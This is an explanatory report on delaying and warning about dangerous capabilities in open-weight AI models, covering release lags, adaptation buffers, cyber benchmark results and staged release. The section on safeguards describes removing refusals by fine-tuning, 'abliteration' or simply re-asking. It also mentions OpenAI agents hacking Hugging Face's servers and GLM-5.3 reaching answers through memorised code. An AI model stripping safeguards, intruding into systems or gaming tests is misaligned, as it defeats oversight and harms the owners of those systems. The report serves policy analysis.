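# Delay and early warning as governance goals for powerful open-weight AI models

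## Open weights, and what prevention, delay and early warning mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some of the strongest AI systems of 2026 are open-weight, and nobody can recall them once they are published. If a published model can break into power companies or coach an amateur through making a virus, that skill stays available. So far, closed models, which people can reach only through interfaces the developer controls, have usually gained such skills first, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. Governments and AI companies can try to prevent a dangerous skill from ever becoming downloadable. A less ambitious goal is to delay its arrival and warn the people who must defend against it beforehand. The value of delay and warning depends on a few dates and on what changes when a developer publishes a model.

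### What the weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer takes in text as numbers, combines these with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good, and afterwards they contain nearly everything the model can do. Ergo, a model that Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, or parameters, and uses 55 billion of them for each token (roughly, each word fragment) that it processes, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The weights are stored as files, so anyone who has the files and enough hardware, owned or rented, can run the model.

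*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models. At one end, a company keeps a model to itself. Further along, people can use the model in an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay to have it trained further on the developer's machines. All of these models count as closed. A model becomes open-weight when the company puts its weights up for download. Some developers also publish the training code and data, which is closer to what programmers mean by "open source", but most models called open source are only open-weight. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compared a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it.

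### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs its own model can monitor the requests it receives. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In a September 2026 report, the company also described using the misuse it had caught to strengthen its safeguards, and passing intelligence to the authorities (Anthropic, 2026). When people run a model from downloaded weights, the developer can't see their requests and has no accounts to ban. Amazon's licence for Ergo comes with an acceptable use policy, but the policy does not stop someone who violates it from running the model.

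Some indirect signals of misuse remain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified copy to its source, checks on publicly hosted variants, and inference from the abuse that companies see on comparable closed models. These can reveal kinds of misuse but rarely show who is responsible.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to repair copies that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version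 of gpt-oss, but every existing copy would continue to work as before.

Open and closed models differ most plainly in whether they can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. On 30 June the company announced that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the models despite the order. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor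 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what developers do before release.

### Why the safeguards come off

Developers mainly protect a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, which are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download, but users can change those weights. A few rounds of further training on examples of compliance can weaken or remove it. So can "abliteration", which strips out the model's tendency to refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Often users don't need to change the weights at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier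 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic hope is to make removing safeguards laborious. Most users will never try, so the concern is the few who have both the skill and a reason to.

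### Marginal risk, and what open weights are good for

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to that from models and tools already available, so it depends a great deal on what one counts as already available. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on hands-on troubleshooting knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. The release therefore added little compared with those two models, but it would have added a good deal more if such knowledge had otherwise been available only through monitored interfaces.

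Small increases in risk also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5 percent over the previous level, no single release would look alarming, but the chance would end up 63 percent higher.

Open weights also have advantages. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there. The supplier cannot change or retire the model, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June. Researchers can study the model's internals, including for safety. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

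Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Amazon, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many others, argues more generally that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The signatories also concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that he did not want to ban them. But he doubted that broad access favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attack could move far faster than a vaccine.

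### Who publishes them

Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. In late November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first in its comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, with a score of 46, followed by Tencent's Hy4 (35), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (33) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (32). Thinking Machines, an American company, came next with 31, just ahead of Xiaomi and InclusionAI. Alibaba and MiniMax are the other Chinese developers mentioned most often. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights that month, in the same week that the French company Mistral published those of Large 4.

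American firms are trying to catch up, partly because customers ask them to. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 74.2 percent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with 77.9 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon also ranked Ergo first among US open-weight models on all seven coding tests it used. Meta, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection publish weights too. No single government has authority over all of these developers, so a rule that binds only some of them may barely change when a model with a given skill can be downloaded.

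### Four dates

Take one ability at a fixed level, say helping a novice attack a power grid. Four dates matter:

- **C**: a closed model first has the ability.
- **W**: the people who must defend against it receive a warning.
- **D**: an equivalent model is downloadable.
- **M**: misuse begins at scale.

The *lag* is the time from C to D. The *usable buffer* is the time from W to D, and if W falls after D, there is no buffer. Some invented dates show how much the two can differ.

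| | C | W | D | Lag | Usable buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning | 1 January | 1 February | 1 July | 6 months | 5 months |
| Forecast | 1 January | 1 October, the year before | 1 July | 6 months | 9 months |
| Late warning | 1 January | 1 August | 1 July | 6 months | none |
| Prompt warning, release delayed | 1 January | 1 February | 1 October | 9 months | 8 months |

The lag is the same in the top three rows, so a measured lag gives a defender only half of the information they need. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for general capability since January 2026.

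The goal of *prevention* is that D never comes for a given dangerous capability. This doesn't require a ban on open weights, since a developer could publish a model that lacks the capability. The goal of *delay* is that D comes later than it otherwise would, for instance because developers open access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A delay can succeed even if the weights are eventually published. The goal of *early warning* is that W comes as long before D as possible, which can happen even if D stays the same.

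Proposals often combine these goals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers defer release when they cannot make it safe, and adds that a model which cannot be released safely "must not be released at all". This policy would delay release if someone eventually found adequate safeguards, and otherwise prevent it.

A warning can come before C because people can sometimes forecast a capability. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote, in the safety document for its Deep Research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anyone who acted on that forecast could start preparing before even closed models had the capability.

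Testers can easily give a late warning without meaning to. In July 2026 AISI planned to test the cyber skills of Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights, so defenders would learn the results for that model only after anyone could download it. They did have some earlier warning, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown a large jump in cyber skill in April and set off international warnings. W applies to an ability rather than to a single model, so a test of one model can also warn people about its successors and imitators.

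M is the hardest date to determine. It can fall before D, since criminals misuse closed models too, and theft of a closed model's weights could give hostile actors the ability before any developer publishes an equivalent. It can also fall well after D if attackers are slow to learn. Work that defenders finish between D and M still helps, but they cannot know in advance how long that interval will last, which is a good reason to end the usable buffer at D.

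### The adaptation buffer

The idea of treating this interval as a resource owes much to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an April 2025 essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner. She calls the interval the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare before the capability is widely available. She proposes planning around that period instead of trying to contain the capability indefinitely.

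Toner's buffer starts with a clear forecast of the capability. Those who have to act can use the buffer only once the warning reaches them, so the usable part may be much shorter. For example, a water company might not hear until August about something a laboratory knew in March.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the capability's spread through limited, targeted restrictions. She sees value in the existing practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, for example with uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A month gained either way lengthens the buffer equally, but delaying release also keeps the model from hospitals, banks and safety researchers. Forecasting earlier avoids this, but an earlier forecast is more likely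 to be wrong, and defenders who spend money on a threat that fails to appear may be slower to respond next time.

Neither method is sure to work. Toner herself points out that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already-released models much better at hacking. D would then arrive without a new release that a developer could have postponed.

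## How fast a capability reaches public weights

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, and the companies that spend the most reach each new level first. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months, though the choice of test can double the estimate.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

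Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computation. Chips turn the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*, which here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Write *h* for the first conversion and *a* for the second:

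*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Both conversions improve over time, and each improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the leading company reaches a higher level while the others approach its previous one.

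Pilz and colleagues describe how an imaginary "Capability X" spreads across three kinds of developer. At first nobody can afford to train a model that has it. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor trains one, a mid-sized company does the same some time later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest investor's models are well beyond X.

The cost of using a model also falls. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that output of GPT-4's quality cost about $0.40 per million tokens in mid-2026, down from about $20 three years earlier, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

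The model yields a rough formula for the lag. If the cost of training to any given capability level halves every *H* months, and the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *H* × log₂*R* months. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these give an *H* of about 6.5 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by nearly two years.

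Real followers catch up much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, though its estimates for closed models are rough. For a gap of that size, the formula gives a lag of 23 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch's index of general capability, a difference well within the margin of error.

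Part of the discrepancy may be that language models have improved faster than image classifiers did. The simple model also wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Followers can learn from the leader's products, for instance by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), while export controls on chips hold some of them back. Leaders also keep raising their budgets: GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million. In the formula, every doubling of *R* adds *H* months.

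The third assumption matters most for open weights. In the model, an individual has to wait until they can afford to train an AI system with Capability X. If a mid-sized company publishes the weights of such a system first, the wait ends. When a capability becomes downloadable therefore depends on the first developer who is both able to train an equivalent system and willing to publish it.

Some dangerous capabilities may come from small, specialised models, which are an exception to the rule that the biggest spender gets there first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Monitoring only the largest language models would give no warning of such tools.

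### Fixed-capability targets and frontier targets

Policies that sound alike can work very differently under this model. For example, a government might require safety tests for whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which is a *frontier target*. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, so the government has only those few to deal with this year and probably next year too.

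A government might want to keep one ability out of public hands, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. This is a *fixed-capability target*, and the access effect makes it harder to meet over time. A handful of companies can train such a model at first, then dozens, and later anyone with a modest budget. If the government defines the models it covers by training cost, it has to keep lowering the threshold. With a halving time of 6.5 months, the threshold after two years would have to be about one thirteenth of the original, and the rule would then cover many harmless projects.

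A frontier rule protects against a given capability only while frontier models alone have it, so Pilz and colleagues claim only that oversight of large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread, and to require leading developers to share what they find.

The two targets also call for different measurements. A defender preparing for a fixed capability needs to know how many months remain until it is downloadable, while one who relies on having a better model than the attacker needs to know how much better it is. That advantage may be worth little where a modestly capable model is enough to do the damage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

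### What the measurements found

The broadest measurement is the Epoch AI index on which GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored so close together. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). In October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of three months and about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

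The measured lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly". The scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This is a lenient test for the open model, and the lag grew from four months to six when Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher.

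HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a simpler method used by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. Artificial Analysis often changes what goes into its main index, so he uses a fixed version of another of its indices. For each open-weight model, he starts from the day the weights were released and looks back for a publicly available closed model that had already scored at least as well. Most open-weight models trailed by two to six months. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Amazon's Ergo was 175, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64.

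By 3 December the 64-day lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag is shortest on release days, then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An average over all days, like Epoch's, is therefore higher than a figure taken on a release day.

The most careful figures for cyberattack come from AISI, which ran two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, at four levels of difficulty and with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly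 seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its cyber skills as equal to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a lag of four months. It rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. So in July 2026 the open-weight lag seems to have been shorter for hacking than for overall ability.

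Two stronger models followed within weeks. AISI had planned to wait for Kimi K3's weights, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the results. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. The testers also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards taking over the machine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The US models reached full control on 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

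The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench 410 times and got a complete exploit in 50 of those runs (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The count was 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models whose skills had prompted warnings in April. On this test, an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview four or five months after those warnings.

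The best open-weight models seem to have gone from no full exploits to one in every eight attempts within about a month, and Z.ai achieved this by training GLM-5.2's base model further, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The comparison is loose because different testers ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A defender who knew only the average lag would not have expected this jump. In Pilz and colleagues' account, performance rises smoothly, but a particular capability can appear abruptly once performance is high enough.

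GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 on an index of cyber skills. Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in that index test whether a model can write working exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would make the lag about eight months, though Irregular did not present it as a measurement.

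### Why the numbers differ

**Benchmark choice** probably matters most to the measured lag. One way to measure the lag is to count the time from when a closed model first passes a given score on a benchmark to when an open-weight model passes the same score. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such pairs of models, the lag in 2026 was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

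CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how two models can seem close on a public test alone when a private test shows a large gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on very similar tasks. According to Help Net Security, Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in a test of finding planted flaws in open-source software, and found that memorised code had contributed to about 80 percent of them. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation inflates both groups' scores. It makes the lag look shorter than it is only if open-weight models depend on it more.

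Private tests can make an open-weight model look weaker than it is, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the model through an outside hosting company, which may run it badly. Open-weight models also don't always do worse on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a fully private test of office work on which Kimi K3 scored 1543, second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 with 1574 and ahead of every OpenAI model tested.

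How close a model appears to be to the frontier depends on the test. Some tests are now too easy to show much difference. On three sets of competition mathematics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and the leading US models all scored 95 percent or higher. Harder tests still show a gap. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that people preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of every other model tested, but that it scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, where some American models scored close to 90. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself selected, Kimi K3 was ahead of Fable 5 on 12 and ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30.

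**Unreleased models** make the lag look shorter than it is. All these measurements start from a closed model's public release, but the developer had the capability earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. Adding 114 days to AISI's four to seven months would give roughly eight to eleven months. Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its own figure may be too low.

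**Elicitation** is the work testers put into getting a model's best performance, and it can change results greatly. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task the model could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can keep improving their setup for as long as they hold the weights, so an estimate of the lag based on little elicitation is probably too long.

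The comparison also depends on **price**. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and, by its estimate, $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where repeated attempts help, as they often do in hacking, a test that gives both models the same number of attempts understates what the cheaper one can do for a fixed sum. Not every open-weight model is cheap, however. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on the office-work test and took nearly an hour per task.

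### What a month of lag is worth

A constant lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model trails the leader by *L* months and the doubling time is *T* months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long. At that doubling time, a leader five months ahead can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

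Lyptus found that task length doubled more slowly for hacking, every 9.8 months in the data since 2019 and every 5.7 months in the data since 2024. The table shows the leader's advantage in task length at each of the three doubling rates.

| Task length doubles every | 4-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (hacking, since 2019) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
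| 5.7 months (hacking, since 2024) | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 3.6 months (mostly software, METR 2026) | 2.2 times | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |

A four-month lag at the fastest rate of progress is a larger capability gap than a seven-month lag at the slowest. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the frontier and probably six. He thought the lag was shorter in months than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

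This is fairly good news for a defender with access to the best closed models, since their tools may be pulling further ahead of the attacker's even if the lag shrinks a little. It doesn't help someone who has to fix a water company's computers before a known capability becomes downloadable. That person still has five months to do the work, and the capability that arrives at the end is a bigger step up from the last one.

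### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that open-weight models are taking less time to match closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed model did something new, and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the era's first closed model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which they date from Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

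The trend covers only three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and open-weight developers took six months to match GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on the composite score, but the authors say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, expects little change in how far open models lag behind the frontier. In February, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that the lag was holding at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. He argues that the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter, that public benchmarks are easy to overfit, and that a model's average score can hide a terrible result on one test. He makes an exception for coding, where public code is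 plentiful and a computer can check the answers. If he is right, hacking may be an exception too, since much of it is coding and a computer can often check whether an exploit worked. His view of the gap had changed somewhat by July, when Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* placed Kimi K3 closer to the frontier than any open model since DeepSeek R1.

DeepSeek R1 also accounts for much of the disagreement about the trend. Open models appear to be catching up if the graph starts with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but falling behind if it starts with R1 in January 2025. yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with V3 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. However, Business Standard reported that Mozilla's average difference in scores was close to zero after R1 and had widened to 3.3 percentage points by mid-2026.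 The clock method described above also gives its shortest lag around R1 and a longer one since, on both private and public benchmarks.

Mozilla's September report shows how heavily extrapolations depend on the estimated doubling times. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Two months later, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If that is the frontier's rate and open-weight models still double every 3.9 months, they are slowly falling behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has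 described the report as partly advocacy, but the extrapolation would be just as sensitive to these estimates if someone else had made it.

Despite this dispute, the cyber figures changed fairly little during 2026. Earlier in the year, Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months. AISI measured four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI measured six to seven in October. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, but GLM-5.3 has since repeated at least part of it with a lag in the same range. A defender would be unwise to count on more than about six months after a closed model's public release, and on some tasks should expect four or fewer.

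### From a data centre to a home computer

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run it. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Both gaps are larger than the one between open and closed models. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure applies to models that a company runs for its customers, so it overstates what most people could do with the weights on their own.

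The access effect also closes this gap. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, an ability that becomes downloadable four to seven months after it first appears in a closed model would run on a good home computer at most five to eight months after becoming downloadable. But the finding is old, and the frontier has since moved to much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, the previous open-weight flagship.

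How much the second wait matters depends on the attacker. A state or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent the hardware to run the large model on the day its weights appear, so it doesn't have to wait any longer. A teenager with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model or pay someone to host the large one, and the host might notice how the teenager is using it.

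## Holding the weights back for a set time

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still choose when to do so. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested the model's hacking skills, and OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nearly nine months in 2019. Both are examples of *staged release*, in which a developer opens access in steps and publishes the full weights last. Two weeks adds only slightly to a lag of four to seven months, so a wait that short does little good unless somebody uses the time well.

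### From internal testing to public download

A staged release usually starts with internal testing. The developer's staff measure what the model can do, and careful developers also train a copy to misbehave, since an attacker with the weights can do the same. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model, remove material from the training data or cancel the release. Changes are easiest at this stage because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet.

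Next the developer gives access to vetted partners, such as security firms, who know things its own staff don't and may find dangerous abilities it missed. The partners can also use the model to find flaws in widely used software and report them to its maintainers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, although it has kept that model closed.

The third step is a hosted service that anyone can use. Thousands of users try things that no tester thought of, and the developer can still tighten a filter the same day or go back to an earlier version. Outside evaluators can also run their own tests.

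However, the developer can't learn from a hosted service what people will do once they can change the weights and leave out the filters. Two weeks of hosting without incident are therefore weak evidence that the published weights would be safe. The copies that the developer deliberately trained to misbehave provide much better evidence.

Publishing the weights is the last step, and it ends the developer's control over the model. The developer can still help people fix the software that the model is good at attacking, but attackers now have the model too.

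### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and could turn a one-line prompt into a passable news article. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It then published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest on 5 November.

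OpenAI released the model in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. It could not take back a version once it was out, but each one helped it predict the effects of the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline.

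Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. The company explained its reasoning in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

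By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it's hard to know what to conclude from that. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case the wait achieved little beyond practice. Or the wait may have helped by giving people time to get used to machine-written text. OpenAI also couldn't monitor how people used the versions they had downloaded, so it may have missed some misuse.

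The last eleven weeks of the delay protected even less than OpenAI intended, because another version of the model was already public. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train.

Still, publishing a series of sizes gives outsiders real weights, which a hosted service does not, so they can study what happens when people retrain them, as the Middlebury researchers did. The method works only if the smaller model is harmless enough to release without being able to recall it, and similar enough to the larger one to be informative. If a dangerous ability appears abruptly at the largest size, testing the smaller versions won't reveal it.

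### Safety delays and ordinary launch schedules

Many developers announce a model before they publish its weights, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Z.ai was already hosting GLM-5.2 on 14 June 2026, and CAISI dates the open-weight release to 16 June. Z.ai chose the time of that release for publicity. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), it picked 5:21 because the US order against Anthropic's models had arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon.

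Longer gaps were common that spring. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six models, including GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6, whose weights were still unpublished in early April. The companies said the models needed more work.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). It published the weights on 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that they came with a technical report and some of the software needed to run such a large model across many chips. Moonshot may have needed the eleven days to get all this ready, and being a model's only host for a while also brings in revenue. It does not seem to have given a safety reason for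 the delay.

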